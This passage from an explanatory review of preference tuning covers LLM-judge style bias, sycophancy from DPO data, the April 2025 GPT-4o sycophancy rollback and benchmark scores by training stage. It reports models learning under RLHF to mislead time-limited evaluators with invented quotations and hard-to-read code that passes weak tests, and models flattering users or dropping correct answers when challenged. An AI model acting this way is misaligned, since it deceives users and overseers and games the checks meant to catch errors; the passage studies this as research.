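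Some biases may be impossible to remove with a simple edit. Fein and colleagues found that reward models gave slightly higher or lower scores to text resembling the output of particular language models. On average, this explained about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers, but for some individual language models it explained between 4% and 16%. The researchers couldn't remove this bias cleanly because, like the tendency to side with a mistaken user, it was too mixed up with useful information.

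### LLM judges and SOS-Bench

An LLM judge's overall scores can track style more closely than correctness, even when the judge is told to assess both. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested this with Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an older version of GPT-4. They told the judge to assess correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style separately before giving an overall verdict. Across the models they compared, style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, averaged over four judges. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

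The figure for style is less worrying than it looks. Correctness also correlated strongly with the overall score, and in a closer analysis of 12,000 judgements, marks for correctness, completeness and style largely rose and fell together. A single general impression may have influenced every mark. The instructions also defined good style as varied vocabulary and sentence structure without needless lists, so a high mark for style was not simply a mark for formatting.

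Direct edits to the answers are better evidence. Feuer and colleagues took the top-scoring model's answers and altered all of them in one way at a time. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the judge's score by 13%. Making the vocabulary repetitive lowered it by 8%, making the answers concise by 63%, and making them sarcastic by 96%, about seven times as much as the factual errors.

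These edits differed in size, though. The sarcasm ran through every sentence, whereas the error usually affected one sentence in a long answer. Shortening also removed some substance. In one printed example, the short version left out aggregation and filtering, which the full answer gave as examples of data processing. The experiment shows that a judge can overlook a planted error, but it cannot measure how much weight judges give to style relative to accuracy.

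Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style") to compare judges' preferences with measured abilities. It combines 19 existing benchmarks containing about 152,000 questions, all with known answers. The benchmarks fall into three groups: world knowledge, which includes reasoning, maths and coding as well as facts; instruction following, which includes checks of explicit requirements; and safety, which covers topics such as toxic output, social bias and responses to harmful requests.

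Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with any of the three, but their evidence supports a weaker claim, that the judge's ranking agrees only moderately with tests that have known answers. Among eight leading models, scores on Arena-Hard-Auto had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two older collections of such tests. LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, these estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9.

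A comparison of models before and after DPO is more informative, because it holds the base model and SFT data fixed. Feuer and colleagues applied DPO with the same preference data to three versions of Llama 3 8B, which differed in their SFT data. The table shows the changes in points:

| SFT data | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
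| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

In all three versions of the model, the LLM judge's score rose and world knowledge fell. The changes in instruction following were smaller than the margin of error, and only one version became much safer. A large gain with an LLM judge can therefore accompany a small loss of knowledge, but we can't tell how often this happens from three versions of one small model trained on one set of preferences.

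Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the newer judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness, and they also chose flattering responses much more often than people did.

### When style helps and when raters notice errors

A preference for elaborate answers can be reasonable. People chose lists even when the content stayed the same, but a reader who has to follow steps or compare options may well find a list easier to use. Hosking and colleagues also found that ratings rose with length only until answers became repetitive.

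Fuller explanation may also make answers better. Singhal and colleagues trained models with a reward for length alone. A simulated panel of raters preferred these models' answers to the SFT model's nearly as often as it preferred answers from ordinary RLHF (56% against 58% on WebGPT). Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers produced even longer answers, but they won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetitive filler and pushed the model to be more descriptive.

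Raters also catch many faults, especially those visible in the text itself. When Hosking and colleagues included an answer written for a different request, workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. Workers agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal but much less on whether it was factually correct, which takes effort to check. They seem to have relied on first impressions instead of checking, since they also reported more factual errors in the mismatched answers, which were no less accurate.

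Lack of time was probably one obstacle to fact-checking. Hosking and colleagues told workers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia and paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes reading the request and both answers and checking them for errors. Few workers can have looked up many claims in that time.

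Workers also missed errors when they could read the source, as in tasks that asked the model to summarize a news article. They had to mark any answer that misrepresented the material in the request. Of the answers in the ordinary tone, workers marked 5.0% and the researchers marked 15.2%. The researchers probably had more time, more practice and a clearer idea of what to look for, but the experiment doesn't show how much each of these advantages mattered.

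Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters better conditions. The posts and summaries were short, and everything needed to check a summary was in the post. The raters received detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). This shows that training can bring hired raters close to the researchers' standard, but it doesn't prove that their judgments were accurate, since a confident tone could mislead both groups.

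A checklist can also help. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, workers who looked for specific errors gave overall ratings that tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the ratings from workers who gave only an overall rating.

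## Does tuning make answers more correct or more convincing?

When raters overlook errors, training on their judgements may leave those errors in place or make them harder to notice. To find out which happens, researchers have to measure approval and correctness separately, before and after tuning, on tasks with known answers.

### An experiment with evaluators short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with 45 evaluators and two tasks. The first task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers to each question and wrote an argument for its choice. The second used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A correct program must pass all the tests for its problem.

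The experiment distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. The human reward is 1 if an evaluator with limited time believes the output is correct. The model learns only from the training reward, an automatic score that stands in for the human reward. The worry is that training will raise the human reward without raising the true one.

Wen and colleagues tried three training rewards. One reward model for QuALITY was trained on people's ratings of individual arguments about its passages. Another was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. APPS had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how evaluators worked and found that they wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. They then set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in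 the collection. This rule agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Only the Arena reward model was trained on pairs of answers, and the APPS version is closer to RLVR with a poor checker.

The two chat models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, were small and went through SFT and then PPO. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage, which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read in full. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after PPO.

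PPO barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved more of them:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

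The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, about 100 in each setup. In samples of that size, increases of 18 to 24 points are too large to be due to chance. In the second row, evaluators had an error rate of 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Their approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points while their overall approval rose by only six, so they probably approved right answers less often than before. The six-point rise might be partly due to chance.

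Evaluators put in at least as much effort on the tuned model's answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both conditions. They spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, making more errors after PPO.

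The evaluators' written comments suggest how the outputs changed. Before PPO, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was better. On a question about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the tuned model chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the statistics as a reason.

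The tuned programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators found them hard to read and relied on tests instead. In one case, both models wrote incorrect programs. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its layout made the mistake easy to find. The tuned model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

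As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward and had evaluators judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but overall approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. On reading questions, the model learned to choose better answers without learning to argue for them, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

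### What the models could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the published code and found a serious problem in the reading experiments. After PPO, their copy of the chat model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, either A or B. The original team's SFT model, the starting point for PPO, already chose B 88.5% of the time.

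The cause seems to have been missing information. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. In about 86–88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that it did not. This judgement deserves some trust, because GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full passages. Without that information, the chat model could do little better than guess, and its accuracy was about 52% before PPO and 50% after it.

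The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but no part of the passage. A reward model with only these inputs can score how plausible an argument sounds but has almost no way to detect whether it is true. Training on such a score should therefore leave accuracy unchanged, as with the reward for polish in the earlier worked example.

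Chandna and colleagues then fixed these faults and repeated the experiment with the Arena-trained type of reward model. They gave both the chat model and the reward model the full passage, which was too long for Llama 2, so they used Llama 3.1 8B instead. They also had the chat model write its reasoning before its choice instead of after it, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time, as the training reward rose, accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%.

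Some of that gain may come from recovering an ability the model already had. Accuracy starts at only 36%, below chance for a question with two options, which Chandna and colleagues attribute mostly to a light SFT stage. It also dips early in training, when many answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. Part of the improvement probably comes from learning to finish an answer in the required form. Even so, a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences led to more correct answers once it was given the evidence.

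In a control run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened passages and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the gain depended on the full passage. Unlike in their copy of the original experiment, however, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The new model or the new instructions must have prevented that decline, but the team did not test the two separately. Their evidence therefore does not fully support their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the original pattern.

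The reanalysis also repeated only one of the three setups, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and it included no new human evaluation. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly still gets 28% wrong, and only another study with people could show whether its arguments for those wrong answers are more convincing than before.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues regard the flaws in the reward as part of the design. Wen and colleagues argued in reply that a reward model without access to the article imitates realistic supervision, because people with little time cannot check every answer against a long article either. They had not instructed or trained the model to deceive anyone. They added that common training software cuts long inputs, and that smaller companies may lack the computing power to avoid cutting them.

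This defence works better for the reward model than for the chat model, because raters often judge claims whose sources they haven't read. But a developer who wants a chat model to answer questions about an article would normally let it read the article. If the model can't answer correctly without the article, tuning can only make its answers more persuasive. The 2024 paper described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and mentioned neither restriction.

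The programming result is more reliable, though Chandna and colleagues found faults there too. The study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code. Yet the main incentive to mislead was the reward for passing two easy tests, which Wen and colleagues had described openly. A model trained on that reward can be expected to write programs that pass easy tests, and evaluators also wrote easy tests.

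People in the experiment approved more wrong outputs after training, and no fault in the code changes that. But the training reward in the reading task depended unusually little on correctness. The figures show how much more convincing a wrong answer can become under such a reward, and they are a poor guide to what happens when raters or reward models can check at least some of the facts.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of disregard for truth in language models, found that both satisfaction ratings and misleading language increased after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating passed 80%, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked became more common. On a second benchmark, about political neutrality, weasel words increased by 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2% and paltering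 (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%. These measures cover how an answer argues, so they don't show how many more of its claims were false.

### Sycophancy from harmless-looking pairs

Training can also change how a model responds when a user objects to its answer. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the rate of sycophantic agreement, which is the share of cases in which a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and chose only questions that all 49 models in their study answered correctly. After the model's first answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately.

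Their main subject was OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and the model after each training stage. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and was 33% after RLVR. DPO therefore made the model less steadfast, while its MMLU accuracy rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.5%.

No human raters chose the DPO pairs. For about half of them, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's answer would usually be better. (This approach is called delta learning, because the trained model learns from the difference between the two.) For most of the others, GPT-4.1 picked the better and the worse answer from the output of 23 models. Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT model on different parts of these data and on new pairs:

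| Training added to the SFT model | Gives up a correct answer | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| DPO on all the original pairs | 31.6% | 57.5% |
| DPO on the pairs picked by GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 57.2% |
| DPO, Qwen3-32B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% | 57.7% |
| DPO, Qwen3-0.6B preferred to Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 39.3% |
| DPO, OLMo 2 32B preferred to OLMo 2 7B | 11.9% | 57.6% |
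| SFT on the chosen answers only | 21.3% | 58.0% |

(The main text puts the fourth figure at 35%.) Reversing the labels almost eliminated sycophantic agreement, but it also taught the model to prefer the weaker model's answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Part of that drop came from long-winded answers, since in 21% of cases the model did not state a choice within the test's short limit.

The mathematics of DPO suggests why the choice of writers matters so much. Suppose that someone sees two answers, a and b, and knows that the large model wrote one and the small model the other. Let p_L(y) and p_S(y) be the probabilities that the large and the small model give to an answer y. The odds that the large model wrote a are then

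p_L(a) p_S(b) : p_L(b) p_S(a)

The Bradley–Terry formula gives exactly these odds if each answer's score is log [p_L(y) / p_S(y)]. The scores that best fit the labels therefore reward anything the large model does more often than the small one, whether or not it makes an answer better.

Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6% of the time. If training rewards a behavior by the log of the ratio between the two models' rates, yielding to the user should earn about log 22, or 3.1, more reward. A reward for the difference between the models could explain why the trained model was far more sycophantic than either of the models that wrote its data, whereas imitating Qwen3-32B would not.

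To test this idea, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the writers' own rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. In the OLMo 2 row of the table, the larger model was the less sycophantic of the two. Training on its preferred answers improved MMLU accuracy as much as training on the Qwen pairs did, but did not increase sycophantic agreement. At least on this test, the extra accuracy did not require extra sycophancy.

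The formula doesn't explain how the habit spread from one kind of conversation to another, because the data contained almost no disputes to learn from. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A search found just 11 examples in which the user corrected the model on a fact, and in those the user was typically asking for an update the model had missed. Both answers complied, and the chosen one was simply better written.

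Blank and colleagues used an LLM judge to test whether the chosen answers tended to agree with users in subtler ways, a tendency that training could also have amplified, as Shapira and colleagues describe. They did not find one. About 6% of both chosen and rejected answers endorsed the user's position. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true. The data therefore appear to have trained the model to correct mistaken users.

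The researchers also could not trace the effect to particular examples. They removed up to 60,000 pairs that an analysis of the model's internal activity had marked as most responsible, and the rate of sycophantic agreement barely changed. Larger random samples of the large-over-small pairs produced more of it, and 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official DPO model. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole collection, an unwelcome case of learning that carries over between prompts.

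The contrast between good and bad answers appears to matter more than the chosen answers themselves. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that use both good and bad answers all produced at least as large an increase as DPO. But preference tuning does not always raise the rate. In Tülu 3 8B, whose DPO pairs came from a judge choosing among answers from many models, the rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but replaced those answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

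The size of the effect also depends on how the user objects. DPO changed how OLMo 3 responded to objections that offered no alternative answer, but it made little difference when the user named a particular wrong option. In that test, the model gave way 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The SFT model already yielded to nearly every such objection, so DPO had little room to raise the rate.

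These rates are also hard to interpret because the model had answered every question in the test correctly, so every change of answer counted as a failure. The experiment can't distinguish a tendency to please from a general willingness to reconsider, which might also lead a model to correct more of its real mistakes. Under either explanation, the model is less reliable after DPO when a user objects to a correct answer. The experiment also covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of factual question.

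### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case from a deployed product, users' approval helped lead to the release of a worse model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

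The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of the model's memory of past conversations, and an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably added to the shift. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

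Feedback of this kind differs from the judgements of paid annotators, which InstructGPT and most textbook accounts of RLHF rely on. An annotator compares several answers to someone else's request, follows written instructions and has to judge every item. A user rates one answer in their own conversation, without instructions and only when they choose to. Users may know things that an annotator couldn't, such as whether the advice worked, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also have a personal reason to approve of an answer that calls their plan brilliant. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between the two kinds of feedback. They accept that optimizing for user feedback has led models to mislead people in real products, but doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how often annotator feedback does so.

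*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how a team repeatedly retrained chat models already in public use, identifies several problems with such ratings. Users often gave no thumbs-up when the chat model asked a useful clarifying question but gave one when the final answer came, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, which linked approval with flattery. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that the predictor could score well by recognizing the type of request and ignoring the quality of the answer.

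These predictors ranked models much as the team's ordinary reward model did, so they seemed sound at first. After an experiment using them directly as a target for reinforcement learning failed, the team kept them only as an additional score for ranking sampled answers.

OpenAI's tests before release had a similar gap, since none of those that governed the release measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and results from a small user trial suggested that people liked the new model. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but their concern was mostly with its tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the impressions of a few testers and released the model.

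The episode is stronger evidence about how well user trials detect sycophancy than about what causes it. OpenAI published no figures for sycophancy before and after the update, and because it changed several things at once, outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs data contributed. Users also gave each thumbs rating to a single answer, so this was not preference tuning on pairs. But the failure of the user trial is hard to dispute, since OpenAI ran the trial itself and withdrew the model within days. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when trial users prefer the new model.

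## Test scores before and after preference tuning, skill by skill

Researchers save a copy of a model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of its training. By giving each checkpoint the same test with known answers, they can see which stage changed which skill.

### The first large models

Early comparisons gave little evidence that preference tuning made models more capable. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), French-to-English translation, and HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Mixing pre-training text into the RLHF stage reduced these losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the other scores stayed below GPT-3's.

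OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. RLHF made almost no difference to the average score, which was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the tuned one.

Preference tuning made GPT-4's probabilities less trustworthy. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it considers 70% likely, about 70% are right. On part of MMLU, the average gap between probability and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. The exact solution of the RLHF objective suggests one reason. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 70%, and such answers are right 70% of the time. If the answer's reward exceeds the alternative's by β, the weight of the KL penalty, training multiplies its odds by 2.7 and raises its probability to 86%, even though such answers are still right only 70% of the time.

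### Tülu 3

Newer open models gained much more from preference tuning, mostly in mathematics. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for three model sizes after SFT, DPO and RLVR. For the 8B model, DPO raised accuracy from 31.5% to 42.0% on MATH, which contains competition problems, and from 76.2% to 84.3% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems. It also raised the score on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow explicit instructions such as word limits, from 72.8% to 81.1%.

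The score on AlpacaEval 2 nearly tripled, from 12.4% to 33.5%. In this test, an LLM judge compares answers and the result is corrected for length. The average across all 12 tests rose from 60.6 to 64.7, and AlpacaEval accounts for only part of that gain. Without AlpacaEval and the safety score, the average still rose from 62.1 to 65.5. RLVR then added less than half a point to the 12-test average.

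Results differed for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. DPO raised its AlpacaEval score by 19 points but lowered its MATH accuracy from 63.4% to 59.9%. RLVR then raised its MATH accuracy to 67.3%. In Feuer and colleagues' three models, a judge's approval and correctness similarly diverged after DPO.

SFT usually changes test scores more than DPO does. In *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), SFT on Tülu 3's examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score over 14 tests from 41.7 to 50.3. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), DPO on Tülu 3's preference pairs raised the average of a model already trained this way from 50.1 to 54.0.

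### OLMo 3

The fullest record of scores by stage comes from OLMo 3, a later family of models from the Allen Institute. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. Instruct answers directly, while Think first writes out long reasoning that the user need not read. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used correctness checks for mathematics, code and explicit instructions, but an LLM judge's scores for general chat, so it was not pure RLVR.

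These are the scores of the 7B Instruct model, averaged over three runs:

| Test | What it measures | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 | A harder mathematics contest | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 30.0 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| IFEval | Explicit instructions | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
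| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | An LLM judge's preference | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

DPO accounted for about two thirds of the total gain on MATH, three quarters on GPQA and a little under half on AIME. It did not improve programming at this size, where the whole gain came from the last stage. But in the 32B Instruct model, DPO raised the LiveCodeBench score from 35.4 to 49.6. Knowledge scores changed little. The score on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 16.5 to 20.7 with DPO and then fell to 14.1.

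The last stage also raised MATH by almost eight points and AIME by 21, but the AlpacaEval score, which reflects a judge's preferences rather than correctness, fell slightly. In the 32B model, AlpacaEval fell from 69.7 to 59.8 while AIME accuracy nearly doubled.

Ettinger and colleagues began the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. That checkpoint scored 94.4 on MATH and 69.6 on AIME 2024, but further training on answers without reasoning traces lowered the scores to 65.1 and 6.7, the Instruct model's starting scores before DPO. Much of the skill that DPO appeared to add had therefore been present one step earlier, in a model that wrote out its reasoning, and even the final Instruct model did not recover all of it. This makes elicitation the more likely explanation for the large gains in the table, although the second round of SFT may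 also have erased some skills that later stages had to rebuild.

In the 7B Think model, DPO helped less evenly:

| Test | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

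Here DPO provided nearly all of the gain in programming and raised AIME scores by five points from an already high level, but it lowered MATH and IFEval scores by two points each. The final stage reversed both losses and added 12 points on IFEval, which tests a skill that was checked directly during that stage's training.

DPO and the last stage, reinforcement learning, produce partly different gains. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the Think model with and without DPO beforehand. The average score over ten tests was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after all three. On GPQA, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 45.8 to 42.7 when it directly followed SFT, but raised it from 48.6 to 50.2 when it followed DPO. Each figure comes from a single run.

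Two features of the evaluation may have inflated the models' scores. Ettinger and colleagues used the evaluation's test suite to choose the amount of training data and the best checkpoints. They removed training examples that matched test questions, but Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, still found overlaps of 7% to 30% for six tests, including IFEval and parts of MATH, though GSM8K was clean. Such overlap would inflate the scores at every stage, so it affects the scores themselves more than the differences between stages.

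### Learning from the contrast between two models

All of the roughly 200,000 preference pairs for OLMo 3's Think model came from delta learning, with Qwen3 32B writing the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The Instruct model's data also included pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. Because the labels did not come from human raters, these gains show how much training on pairs can raise test scores, but very little about the effect of human approval.

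A label based on size does not establish that the preferred answer is right, but it carries information about correctness on average. On AIME 2024, the large Qwen model was right 80.3% of the time and the small one 11.2%. If those rates held for every problem, the scores that best fit the labels would favour a correct answer over a wrong one by

log [(0.803 / 0.112) / (0.197 / 0.888)] ≈ 3.5

This is about as large as the reward in the same preference pairs for giving in to a user who objects, so one stage of tuning could make the model both better at mathematics and more sycophantic.

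Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, claim that the preferred answers need not be good in absolute terms. A model can improve on pairs in which both answers are worse than what it writes already, as long as one is better than the other. They compared DPO on such pairs with SFT on the preferred answers alone, and Ettinger and colleagues later made the same comparison for OLMo 3. The scores are averages over different sets of tests, so they can be compared only within a row:

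| Model trained | Source of the pairs | Before | SFT on preferred answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Older, weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Older, weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own answers over a 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

SFT on the preferred answers lowered scores in every case, while DPO, which trains on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, raised them. SFT makes everything in the preferred answer more probable, including its mistakes and limitations, whereas DPO rewards what the better writer does more often than the weaker one. The direction of the contrast mattered, since the average score fell to 63.2 when Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in the third experiment.

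The gains in the first three rows are small. Geng and colleagues ran a larger experiment on the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 57.2 on 11 tests. They kept Tülu 3's prompts but took the preferred answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. DPO on the official data, which had relied on far larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, raised it to 63.0.

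The gain on MATH, from 31.2% to 42.6%, could be ordinary learning from a stronger model, because Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1% on that test, although it matched the Tülu model on average. GSM8K gives clearer evidence that weak data can help. Training on the contrast between Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which solved 66.2% of the problems, and the 0.5B version, which solved 39.2%, raised the Tülu SFT checkpoint from 76.0% to 79.8%.

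Geng and colleagues also prove that such gains are possible for simple classifiers. Each model in the proof is a vector in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the true one. For example, a student might be right 80% of the time and its two teachers 60% and 53% of the time. The teachers' vectors then have components of 0.3 and 0.1 along the true direction. Subtracting the weaker teacher's vector from the stronger one's leaves 0.2 of the true direction plus a mixture of the teachers' errors. With so many dimensions, those errors almost never line up with the student's own. Moving the student a short distance along the difference therefore improves it with high probability, but moving it a long way can make it worse because the teachers' errors build up.

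The best amount of preference tuning for OLMo 3 Instruct depended on the skill. In experiments, scores on AlpacaEval and on a test of logic puzzles peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME scores were still rising.

The same mechanism can change style alone. Another of Geng and colleagues' experiments used a Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. In each training pair, the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. SFT on the preferred answers reduced the model's average to 4.4. DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Since both answers in each pair had fewer headings than the model's own, the model can only have learned the direction of the difference, and it then used far more headings than any answer in the data.

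Contrast doesn't always help, and pairing Qwen 2.5 72B with the 32B or 14B version made the Tülu model worse. Ettinger and colleagues modernized an older recipe by replacing its answer writers and its judge with better ones. This raised the score on AlpacaEval, which measures a judge's approval, from 35.2 to 47.5. The average over nine tests stayed at about 55.5, because most answers were now good and the pairs had little contrast. They then added weak models' answers to the pool and rejected the worst answer to each prompt. AlpacaEval barely changed, at 47.0, but the average rose to 57.4, so most of the gain in correctness here came from making the rejected answers worse.

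In OLMo 3, unlike in the original idea, the model that wrote the preferred answers was much stronger than the model being trained, with an average score of 83.2 against 70.3. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that imitating those answers failed because the earlier SFT data were even better. DPO may still have transferred some of the larger model's knowledge, and such a gain would not show that a model can improve by training on preference pairs without outside help.

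### Human labels and correctness labels

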